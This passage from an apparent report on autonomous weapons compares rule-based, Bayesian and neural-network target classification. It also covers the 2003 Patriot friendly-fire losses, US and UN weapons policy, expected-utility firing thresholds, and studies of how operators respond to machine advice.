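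Programmers call software deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same output. "Repeatable" is a clearer word for this. In arguments about weapons, "deterministic" often means that the software doesn't represent uncertainty, so it classifies an aircraft as hostile or not hostile, never as 89% likely to be hostile. Rule-based classification is deterministic in this second sense, which is how the term is used below.

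Deterministic software can represent uncertainty. A Bayesian network with exact inference calculates probabilities without randomness, so the same readings always produce the same probability, such as 89%.

Some Bayesian networks can give different results for the same inputs. Exact calculation can take too long in a large network, so programs sometimes estimate the probability from random samples. With 1,000 independent samples, estimates of a true 89% typically vary by about one percentage point between runs. If the weapon fires at 90% or above, roughly one run in six will wrongly reach that threshold. Programmers can make the estimate repeatable by starting the random-number generator from the same point each time, but the estimate may then be slightly wrong every time.

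Deterministic software can still surprise its users, because sensor readings in the field rarely repeat exactly. A commander needs to know how the weapon will respond to untested readings.

### One aircraft, two programs

Suppose a radar is tracking an unknown aircraft. A deterministic program with a single rule labels the aircraft hostile if it is fast, sends no valid reply to an identification signal and is outside the civil air lanes. Otherwise, the program labels it not hostile.

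The Bayesian network takes the same three readings and uses the invented figures from the previous section. The likelihood ratios are 2 for a fast aircraft, 9 for no reply and 4 for a position outside the lanes. An intelligence warning is in force, so the probability that the aircraft is hostile starts at 10%. The three ratios multiply to 72, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

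| Readings | Rule list | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | Hostile | 89% |
| Speed missing, other two hold | Depends on the programmer | 80% |
| Position missing, other two hold | Depends on the programmer | 67% |
| No identification signal sent, other two hold | Depends on the programmer | 47% |
| Fast aircraft wrongly recorded as slow, other two hold | Not hostile | 70% |
| Airliner with a broken transponder, fast and outside the lanes | Hostile | 89% |

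The programmer has to decide in advance how the rule treats a missing speed reading. If the sensor breaks, counting the blank as "fast" makes the program more likely to call an aircraft hostile, while counting it as "slow" lets every hostile aircraft through. A third label, "unknown", is more sensible, but it treats all three missing readings alike. In the network, losing the identification reading matters much more than losing the speed, because the aircraft's silence was the strongest evidence.

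A speed reading on the wrong side of the cut-off for "fast" reverses the rule list's answer but changes the network's only moderately. Such errors are most likely when the true speed is near the cut-off. If "fast" means over 400 knots, an error of one knot can change the rule list's label from hostile to harmless. The network also sorts speeds into two classes, so the same error lowers its estimate from 89% to 70%. Its designer could make this drop smaller by using more classes.

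The network does no better than the rule list with the airliner. If the airliner's transponder, which replies to identification signals, had worked, the network would have given a probability of 9% instead of 89%. If the network's figures are accurate, about one in nine aircraft with these readings is civil, including this one. The network is overconfident if its figures are inaccurate. For example, the 89% assumes that one civil aircraft in ten fails to reply, but if three in ten do, the correct probability is 73%.

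The network's result also depends on the starting probability. Without the intelligence warning, that probability is 1%, and the same three readings raise it only to 42%. The rule list still labels the aircraft hostile, though its programmer could add the warning as a fourth condition.

The programmer could write a rule list that reproduces every decision of a weapon that fires when the network's probability passes a fixed level. Each of the three readings can be true, false or missing, and the warning can be in force, not in force or unknown, which makes 81 combinations. The list would need one rule for each combination, ending in "fire" or "hold fire". With twenty readings, it would need about 3.5 billion rules. The network is in effect a compact way to write such a list. Its practical advantage is that a designer who learns that transponders fail more often than expected can change one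 number, and every affected decision changes consistently.

### Testing, tracing, labour and speed

Testers can run all 81 combinations through either program and confirm that each output matches the design. To find out whether the design suits the real world, they then need many tracks (radar records of single objects) of known identity. They would need nearly 400 such tracks to confirm, to within three percentage points, that aircraft given a 90% probability of being hostile are hostile nine times in ten.

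A rule list needs no calibration, but testers still have to estimate how often it labels friendly aircraft hostile. If it makes no mistakes on 30,000 friendly flights, they can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about one in 10,000. At that rate, it would make about four mistakes in a campaign with 40,000 friendly flights.

People who work beside the weapon can predict its behaviour more easily if it follows a short rule list than if it uses a Bayesian network. An operator can memorise three conditions, but few could do the network's multiplication in their heads. An operator who had not heard about a new intelligence warning might mistake a jump in the network's estimate from 42% to 89% for a malfunction. Long rule lists lose this advantage because nobody can memorise hundreds of rules with exceptions.

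*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) argues that people will trust autonomous weapons only if they find the weapons' actions predictable, transparent and traceable. A Bayesian network is at least as traceable as a rule list. After a mistaken attack, the log of a rule list would show that three conditions held, while the log of a network would also give the weight of each reading. An investigator could see that the aircraft's silence multiplied the odds that it was hostile by nine, and ask who decided that only one civil aircraft in ten fails to reply. Whoever wrote the rule list presumably also believed that few civil aircraft stay silent, but the code doesn't record that belief.

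The network's main drawback is the labour of obtaining its probabilities. A node needs a separate entry for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it, so a two-state node with ten two-state parents needs 1,024 entries. Designers keep the tables small by leaving out arrows, but this risks counting the same evidence twice. In the example, a designer with limited time should study transponders rather than aircraft speeds, because raising the share of civil aircraft that are fast from 30% to 40% lowers the 89% only to 86%, while the change in the transponder figure lowered it to 73%.

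Speed is rarely a reason to prefer either program in a problem this small, because an ordinary processor can do three comparisons or a handful of multiplications in far less than a millisecond. Exact inference can become very slow in large, densely linked networks, although designers can sometimes compute the answers in advance and store them in a table. People are much slower than either program. Montgomery's paper opens with a fictional missile attack on an American destroyer whose weapons need an operator's permission to fire, and the crew have less than five seconds between the alarm and the impact.

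### Neural networks as a third kind

Rule lists and hand-built Bayesian networks are of little use for interpreting raw images. A small black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a tank. Engineers therefore use neural networks, such as the radar classifiers in the previous section, which learn from labelled examples.

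A trained neural network normally gives the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Its scores also give a rough measure of uncertainty. But it lacks the readable conditions of a rule list, so nobody can look up why it classified a bus as a tank. It also lacks the separate, labelled probabilities of a Bayesian network, so a designer who learns that buses outnumber tanks in the area can't simply find the relevant probability and change it, although correcting the scores afterwards may help.

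Missing evidence is another weakness. If every reading is missing, a Bayesian network returns the base rate. Shaya's radar classifier often named the right type of vehicle from the background alone, and an operator who saw only the label would not know that it was based only on the background.

Testing is also harder because nobody can run every possible image through the program. Testers have to rely on a sample, which may not resemble the battlefield. Retraining a neural network to fix one error can change its answers on any image, so testers have to start again, whereas editing one rule affects only the objects that meet that rule.

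In a chapter written around 2019, the legal researcher Joshua Hughes argued that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) produces programs that cannot grasp context and that people can hardly understand. Such a program can appear to work as intended when it does not. Hughes accepted that using deep learning would be lawful in some very narrow circumstances, but concluded that fully autonomous weapons should not use it to recognise targets unless engineers can overcome both problems. Methods for inspecting neural networks have improved since then, so "hardly understand" is probably too strong now. Even with good tools, though, an inspector still has to reconstruct information that could be read directly from a rule list.

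Designers can combine a neural network that processes the camera image, a Bayesian network that weighs the resulting score against the base rate and other sensor data, and a short list of rules that forbids firing outside a set area. The combined system is still only as good as the neural network's score. If the neural network mistakes a field for a tank, engineers will be able to trace the later steps, but those steps will use a wrong score.

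### The Patriot losses of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system is the best-documented case of rule-based classification going wrong in war. MIT Technology Review explained in 2005 that the system's computers sort radar tracks into classes, including different types of missile, and show the results to the crew as icons. Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

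A British Tornado was the first, on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the air force inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification signal and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

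The inquiry board found contributory causes in nearly every part of the operation:

| Part of the operation | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Software | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them |
| Training and doctrine | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
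| Rules of engagement | They were too weak to stop a crew firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified |
| Battery's equipment | Its communications suite was still on the way from the United States, and it lacked the codes for one of two identification modes |
| Tornado | Its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the crew did not know about |
| Airspace planning | The planners of the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |

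The board also listed misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without working identification equipment. It used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working largely cut off from its headquarters. The crew launched the missile, so this was not an autonomous attack in the sense used here.

The software seems to have worked as its designers intended. It would have passed a test of whether it followed its criteria, because the Tornado met all of them. The criteria were at fault, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

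US Central Command instead attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The two accounts are compatible. The board agreed that a reply in the encrypted identification mode would have prevented the attack, but a system that depends this heavily on one reply needs some protection in case that reply is lost.

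The second jet was an American F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot system had classified one of the two jets as an attacking ballistic missile, which must have been the F/A-18. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries told a command centre that an Iraqi missile was coming, and the centre ordered one of them to prepare to launch. The published summary of the investigation does not explain why both were wrong. If they ran the same software on similar radar data, the second report added much less evidence than the command centre may have supposed. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

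### Whether probabilities would have saved the Tornado

The best argument for Bayesian networks would be the base rate. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, a ratio it described as 4,000 to 1. It reasoned that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill somebody.

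Suppose a network had started with odds of 1 to 4,000 that a track was a missile. Suppose too that every missile fits the flight profile and stays silent, while one friendly aircraft in 100 fits the profile at some point and one in 20 fails to reply. Apart from the 1-to-4,000 ratio, these figures are invented. The combined likelihood ratio is 100 × 20 = 2,000, so the odds become 1 to 2, and the probability of a missile is 33%. The crew fired because they saw a missile icon, and they might well have hesitated if they had seen "33%" instead. The board thought that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

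The result depends heavily on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. If only one in 100 fails to reply, the probability rises to 71%. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier training exercises, so the Pentagon had good evidence for giving less weight to a missing reply. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it counts ballistic missiles, whereas the software had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile.

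But a network in 2003 would have got its base rate from the same organisation that chose the broad criteria. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot would need to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks. Designers preparing for such attacks might have assumed that missiles and friendly aircraft were equally common. On that assumption, the same evidence gives a probability of 99.95%, and the crew would have had even more reason to trust the machine.

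Any one of several simpler remedies might also have prevented the loss without using probabilities: tighter criteria, the missing identification codes, a data link to headquarters or a warning light in the Tornado's cockpit. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the identification system, sharing more information between air defence systems and giving operators more control. These changes carry a risk, since a more hesitant crew may fail to stop a real missile. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

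A network with realistic figures for the base rate and the transponder would probably have given the crew a reason to doubt the icon. It is much less clear that the army would have built such a network before the war, or that a crew trained to trust the system would have acted on the doubt within a minute.

### What weapon reviews, American policy and the UN talks require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges member states to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can hardly judge whether a weapon's use would be lawful without some idea of how it will behave, and Hughes argues that deep learning therefore makes their job harder. They can read a list of rules or question the entries in a Bayesian network's tables, but with a neural network they depend much more on test results.

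The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Senator Ruben Gallego, in a letter to the defence secretary quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), wrote that it ensures weapons "function as expected and intended", operate within geographical limits, allow people to stop them and resist manipulation by an enemy. A weapon with any of the three kinds of software could meet these requirements if its developers can show in testing that it does.

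On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). Gallego (2026) warned in a letter against a revision that shortens testing or limits human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. Shorter testing would probably matter most for neural networks, because testers have few other ways to find faults in them.

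CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for expanding the rules to count programs that combine sensor data and select targets as weapon systems in their own right, wherever they run. Under that approach, a Bayesian network that chose targets for several drones from a headquarters would need its own review, even if each drone had already passed one.

The UN talks have been mostly neutral about technology, as Blanchard and Bruun explain, and governments there have not treated AI as an essential part of an autonomous weapon. The legal concern is whether users can reasonably foresee and control the weapon's effects. This depends on the whole weapon and how people use it, so a crude program in an empty stretch of sea may meet the requirement more easily than a sophisticated one in a city. NATO's principles are similarly general, calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The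 Cove, an Australian Army website. A stricter common standard looks unlikely soon. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a declaration on military AI at a 2026 summit in Spain.

None of these rules explicitly favours deterministic software over probabilistic software. In practice they count most against software that changes itself during a mission. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that learns in real time and alters its own program almost certainly could not go through the testing that military use requires. A Bayesian network that revises its probability that a particular aircraft is hostile does not have this problem, because its probability tables stay as they were when testers approved them. If it also rewrote those tables using data from battle, the weapon would no longer be running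 the software that passed the tests.

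## When to fire, wait or ask a human

A crew that reads "33%" or "89%" on a screen still has to decide what to do. The best action at a given probability depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, and on what the crew or the weapon can do besides firing.

### The firing threshold

If the only options are to fire or hold fire, there are four possible outcomes. ("Civilian" here covers both people and objects.)

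| | Lawful target | Civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Lawful target hit | Civilian hit |
| Hold fire | Lawful target spared | Civilian spared |

Let B be the gain from hitting a lawful target rather than sparing it, and C the loss from hitting a civilian rather than sparing them. Let p be the probability that the object is a lawful target. Compared with holding fire, firing gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p:

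EU(fire) − EU(hold fire) = p × B − (1 − p) × C

Firing has the higher expected utility when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the weapon should fire when

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. In the first worked example, B was 15 and C was 100, so the threshold was 87%. Doubling C raised it to 93%, which is why a probability of 90% was no longer enough.

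The next table keeps C at 99 and changes only B.

| B | Firing threshold | Chance of hitting a civilian at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | about 91% | 1 in 11 |
| 200 | about 33% | 2 in 3 |

A weapon with a 91% threshold can fire when the risk of hitting a civilian is 9%, nine times the risk allowed by a 99% threshold. With B at 200, the formula permits an attack on something that is twice as likely to be civilian as lawful. A designer might choose such a value if the object, when hostile, is about to sink a ship with hundreds of people on board. The formula makes no exception for this case, although the law may forbid an attack on such weak evidence whatever the utilities are. Whoever sets B and C therefore also decides, perhaps without realising it, how likely a target must be to be lawful before the weapon fires.

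An equivalent form of the threshold shows how strong the evidence has to be. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give it for an autonomous weapon that must tell targets from everything else. If P is the base rate of lawful targets, the weapon should fire when the likelihood ratio of its evidence exceeds

(1 − P) / P × C / B

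With B at 10 and C at 99, an attack requires a likelihood ratio of about 2 in an area with five armoured vehicles for every bus, and 396 in an area with 40 buses for every armoured vehicle. A flag from Trumbull's imaginary drone has a likelihood ratio of 9.9, so it would justify an attack in the first area but be far too weak to justify one in the second.

Douer and Meyer's numerical example has a base rate of 20% and a C/B of two thirds, which gives a firing threshold of 40%. It therefore treats a missed target as worse than a mistaken attack. This is less alarming because their non-targets include anything not worth the ammunition, but it would be a strange choice for a street full of civilians.

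### Missed targets and false positives

Raising the threshold for firing makes a weapon spare more civilians but also more lawful targets. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, describes this trade-off. In its simplest form, each object produces a reading on a single scale. Lawful targets tend to produce higher readings than civilians, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The sensor's sensitivity is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. A sensor with a sensitivity of 0 cannot distinguish lawful targets from civilians, while one with a sensitivity of 3 distinguishes them well.

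The table below applies the same three values of B to a sensor with a sensitivity of 2.3, for 1,000 lawful targets and 1,000 civilians.

| B (with C at 99) | Lawful targets hit | Lawful targets missed | Civilians hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 802 | 1 |
| 10 | 561 | 439 | 16 |
| 200 | 927 | 73 | 199 |

Moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better evidence. With B at 10, a weapon whose sensor has a sensitivity of 3 would hit 769 lawful targets instead of 561, and 12 civilians instead of 16.

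The trade-off is much worse where civilians are common. With B at 10 and 40 civilians for every lawful target, a weapon using the sensor with a sensitivity of 2.3 should fire on only about 7% of the lawful targets. A commander might reasonably decide not to send the weapon there. Lowering the threshold to make the weapon more useful would mean acting as if B were larger or C smaller than the commander believes.

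### What a second look is worth

A weapon can often wait and look again. Suppose an object is a lawful target with probability 0.8 and is otherwise a civilian. Hitting a lawful target gains 10, hitting a civilian loses 100, and holding fire is worth 0. Firing at once then has an expected utility of (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) = −12, so the weapon should hold fire.

Now suppose a second sensor confirms 90% of lawful targets and wrongly confirms 5% of civilians. There are four cases:

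| | Probability | Action | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful, confirmed | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Fire | +7.2 |
| Civilian, confirmed | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | Fire | −1.0 |
| Lawful, not confirmed | 0.08 | Hold fire | 0 |
| Civilian, not confirmed | 0.19 | Hold fire | 0 |

An object has a 98.6% probability of being lawful if it is confirmed, which is well above the 91% threshold, and a 30% probability if it is not. Looking again and acting on the result has an expected utility of 7.2 − 1.0 = 6.2, before subtracting any loss from delay.

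The general formula for the value of information is

VOI = Σ P(*r*) × max EU(*a* | *r*) − max EU(*a*)

Here *r* is a possible result of the second look, and "max" means the expected utility of the best action *a*. The sum is the expected utility of choosing after learning the result, and the last term is the expected utility of the best action now. In the example, the best action now is to hold fire, which has an expected utility of 0, so the value of information is 6.2 − 0 = 6.2. A perfect sensor would be worth 8, since the weapon would hit every lawful target and no civilians.

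Information is valuable only if it could change the action. If an object starts with a 99% probability of being a lawful target and fails the second look, the probability falls to 91.2%, still just above the 90.9% threshold for firing. The weapon would fire whatever the result, so the second look has no value. If the starting probability is 30%, passing the second look raises it to only 88%, so the weapon would hold fire whatever the result. This sensor is worth consulting when the starting probability is between about 36% and 99%.

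Waiting also has a downside, which depends on what the weapon would otherwise do. At 0.8 it would hold fire, so a lawful target that escapes during the second look would have escaped anyway. Looking again is therefore better unless the lawful target has at least an 86% chance of escaping first. At 0.95 the weapon would otherwise fire at once, which has an expected utility of 4.5, so looking again is better only if the chance of escape is below 44%. If a hostile object might shoot first, the acceptable delay at 0.95 is even shorter.

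These results assume that the starting probability is calibrated and that the second look is independent of the first, which a second picture from the same camera would not be. If an overconfident weapon puts the probability that an object is a lawful target at 99% when only 80% of such objects are, it fires when it should hold, and its own calculation gives no reason to check.

### An influence diagram for a patrol

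Engineers can put the evidence, the options and the utilities into one model called an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with decisions and utilities added. Designers usually draw uncertain variables as ovals, decisions as rectangles and utilities as diamonds. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the decision-maker will know the variable's value before choosing. To solve a diagram with one decision, a program updates the probabilities and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

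Enderwick and McNaught (2006) built an influence diagram for a patrol that chooses whether to arrest, fire, watch or ignore. The following utilities are invented, not theirs, and apply to a patrol that has met either an attacker or a civilian.

| | Attacker | Civilian | Best when the probability of an attacker is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | −30 | 0 | below 4% |
| Watch | −5 | −1 | 4% to 24% |
| Arrest | +8 | −5 | 24% to 98% |
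| Fire | +10 | −100 | above 98% |

If the patrol could only fire or ignore, these utilities would put the firing threshold at 71%. Adding the option to watch raises it to 87%, and adding arrest raises it to 98%. A drone can watch but cannot arrest, so with the same utilities and evidence it would fire at a person who is 90% likely to be an attacker, while the patrol would arrest them. A fair comparison between soldiers and machines therefore has to include what each can do as well as how accurately each identifies people.

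A fuller diagram would also let the patrol decide again after watching, so the value of watching would include the value of the information gained. Each extra step multiplies the cases that someone has to assign numbers to.

Enderwick and McNaught doubted that anyone could use their diagram quickly. A computer can do the arithmetic in almost no time, so the delay presumably comes from the soldier, who would have to enter observations while watching a possible attacker. A weapon with its own sensors avoids that delay. For a patrol, planners could solve the diagram beforehand and teach soldiers the result, for example to arrest rather than fire unless they are almost certain the person is an attacker.

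### Human approval as information

The expected-utility calculation treats a human who approves or rejects an attack as another source of information about the object. As with a sensor, the value of asking the human depends on how often they approve attacks on lawful targets and how often they approve attacks on civilians. If an operator independently approves attacks on 90% of lawful targets and 5% of civilians, asking them adds 6.2 to expected utility, the same as the second sensor above, before subtracting any loss from delay.

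That value falls quickly if the operator defers to the machine. Suppose the operator approves half of all requests without looking and judges the rest as before. They now approve 95% of lawful targets and 52.5% of civilians. Firing whenever they approve is worth (0.8 × 0.95 × 10) − (0.2 × 0.525 × 100) = −2.9, which is worse than never firing. With these numbers, asking has no benefit once the operator approves about a third of requests without looking.

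The result also depends on what the weapon does when the operator does not answer in time. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only if the human authorises it, while one with a human "on the loop" attacks unless the human stops it. If the operator answers half the requests in time, then at a starting probability of 0.8 the in-the-loop weapon has an expected utility of 3.1 and the on-the-loop weapon −2.9, because the latter attacks when no answer comes. At 0.95 the on-the-loop weapon does better, with 6.4 against about 4.2, because firing without an answer is then better than holding fire. Which default has the higher expected utility therefore depends on the evidence and on the values of B and C.

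An operator may have information the weapon lacks, such as that a funeral is taking place nearby or that a friendly unit has lost its radio. They may also reject a strike because they disagree with the values in the software, and a rejection for that reason is not evidence of what the object is. A program that treats every rejection as evidence that the object is civilian will therefore misinterpret some of them.

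### Measuring the human's share of the decision

Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure how much a human contributes to such a decision. Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty. The entropy of a choice between two actions is 0 bits if the outcome is certain and 1 bit if it is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If Y is the machine's classification and Z is the final action, the human's share is

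Share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the system will fire, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once somebody knows how the machine classified the object. When a human makes the final decision, all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human.

Suppose a machine labels half of all objects "target", and an operator's share is the fraction of the uncertainty (entropy) in their firing decisions that remains once the label is known. An operator who ignores the labels has a share of 100%. One who fires at 90% of objects labelled "target" and 10% of everything else has a share of 47%, and one who departs from the label one time in a hundred has a share of 8%.

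Douer and Meyer then calculated the share for an ideal operator, who is fully rational, knows exactly how good the machine is, has independent information and holds the same values as the machine's designers. The result depends mainly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the operator's. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% when both are good and 60% to 80% when both are poor.

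Differences in values can raise the operator's share. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator and their thresholds are similar, the operator's share is below 10%. It rises to 40–50% if the operator's threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. An operator who thinks the machine recommends firing far too readily has good reason to discount its advice, even though the machine is more accurate.

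Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because a person may formally control a weapon but hardly affect what it does. That person may still get the blame when the weapon kills civilians. If time pressure is ignored, their model gives humans in the loop and on the loop the same share of influence over the outcome, since both have the same information and the final word.

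The conclusion is persuasive for an operator who sees less than the machine does and has no other source of information. But the measure captures how much the operator influences decisions, not whether that influence improves them. An operator who overrules the machine by tossing a coin has a large share and makes the decisions worse, while an operator with a small share can be very valuable. Suppose a machine labels half of all objects "target", and 95% of those are lawful targets. If attacking a lawful target gains 10 and attacking a civilian loses 100, attacking every labelled object has an expected utility of 4.5 per object. An operator who only stops half the attacks on civilians changes one labelled case in 40 and has a share of about 8%, but raises the expected utility to 7 per object.

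The model also assumes that conditions stay the same. Douer and Meyer expected that future weapons would almost certainly outperform humans at telling combatants from non-combatants. That may be true in the conditions for which engineers trained a weapon. But the American missile-recognition program described earlier failed when the sensor and viewing angle changed, and a similar change could reverse the ratio of sensitivities in the human's favor within a single mission. An operator with a small average share of responsibility may be the best safeguard when the weapon's classifications become unreliable, if the operator is still paying attention.

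### How people use automated advice

Real operators are not ideal, so researchers have tested how people respond to a machine's advice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which 60 students played factory inspectors. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, while an aid advised them with a red or green light. Some students did an easy version of the task and others a hard one, and all of them used both an accurate and a less accurate aid.

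| Student's own accuracy | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were good except for students who were poor at the task and had an accurate aid. These students relied on their own judgement far more than they should have. Their combined sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3, so having a human in the loop was worse than just copying the aid.

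Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the opposite problem in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer, and they decided whether to launch a missile.

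In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed 58% of their identifications when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 54% of the time. In a second experiment, 423 online participants reversed 67%, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference. When it communicated only through a text box during the mission, participants still reversed 65% of the time.

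The participants' initial confidence averaged only about 55%, and nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. Deferring to the robot was reasonable if they believed it saw better than they did, although it had warned them that it could be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military target identification and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

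*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer because of that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for the public. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

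The study cannot establish whether training explains the difference, because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The public also took the test three years earlier, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44% to 45% of rounds, and infer that distrust is more common than overtrust. That figure is probably much too high. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of them, there were about 519 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

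Rejecting correct advice can still be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues write that the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected this. In 2003 the Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification and shot down the Tornado. In the experiments, people seem to defer more when they can't check the answer themselves. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's answer only against a fading memory, while the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and the students in Tel Aviv learned after every trial whether they had been right. An operator who sees only a label and a countdown is most like Holbrook's participants.

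Advice may also change what people value. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave 62 US military cadets either a robot or a human assistant for three months of command exercises. The cadets then chose among five options in a hypothetical war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Saving more civilians meant more deaths in total. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive.

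The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Even so, the result casts doubt on human approval as a safeguard against bad values in the software. If the machine's recommendation changes how the operator weighs soldiers against civilians, the operator's approval is weaker evidence that the trade-off is acceptable.

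### Instructions given in advance

Sometimes there is no time to ask a human. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders make their decisions beforehand, in an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which people state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide for themselves. Devitt has three situations in mind: defences that must react faster than a person can, underwater vehicles on voyages too long and uneventful for anyone to watch attentively, and swarms too large for anyone to follow.

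Before signing a directive, commanders would work with the system in development, simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers would slow down simulations of fast systems so that people could examine each decision and the probabilities behind it, and speed up simulations of slow ones. After an incident, investigators could compare the weapon's actions with the directive. Devitt leaves the legal requirements, operational limits and risk assessments to be worked out for each weapon.

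A directive could specify the firing threshold, when the weapon must look again, how long it should wait for a human, and what it does if no answer comes. This would give commanders time to weigh values that they could not weigh properly in a few seconds. But a commander signing a directive cannot know later facts about a particular object, such as that a school bus has broken down beside a tank.

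The medical comparison is also imperfect because patients give instructions about their own bodies, while a commander's directive endangers other people, who have not agreed to it and usually don't know it exists. That is a reason to make directives narrow and have them lapse when conditions change. A directive that let Trumbull's imaginary drone attack whatever it flags might be defensible in the area with few school buses, but not if the front moved to the area full of them.

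## How much doubt the law allows before an attack

A designer who uses the firing threshold from the previous section can justify an attack at almost any probability by choosing suitable values. Lawyers start instead from treaty rules on doubt, which favour civilians but leave open how much doubt should stop an attack.

### The treaty rules

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 52(3) covers houses, schools, places of worship and other objects normally used for civilian purposes. If there is doubt whether such an object is contributing to the enemy's military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

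Neither article gives a probability. Taken literally, they would forbid nearly every attack by a weapon that calculates with probabilities, because the probability it assigns to a target being lawful almost never reaches 100%. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the literal reading because armies have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. If the articles instead applied only when the evidence was evenly balanced, a 51% probability that the target was lawful would be enough to allow an attack, and the articles would protect hardly anyone.

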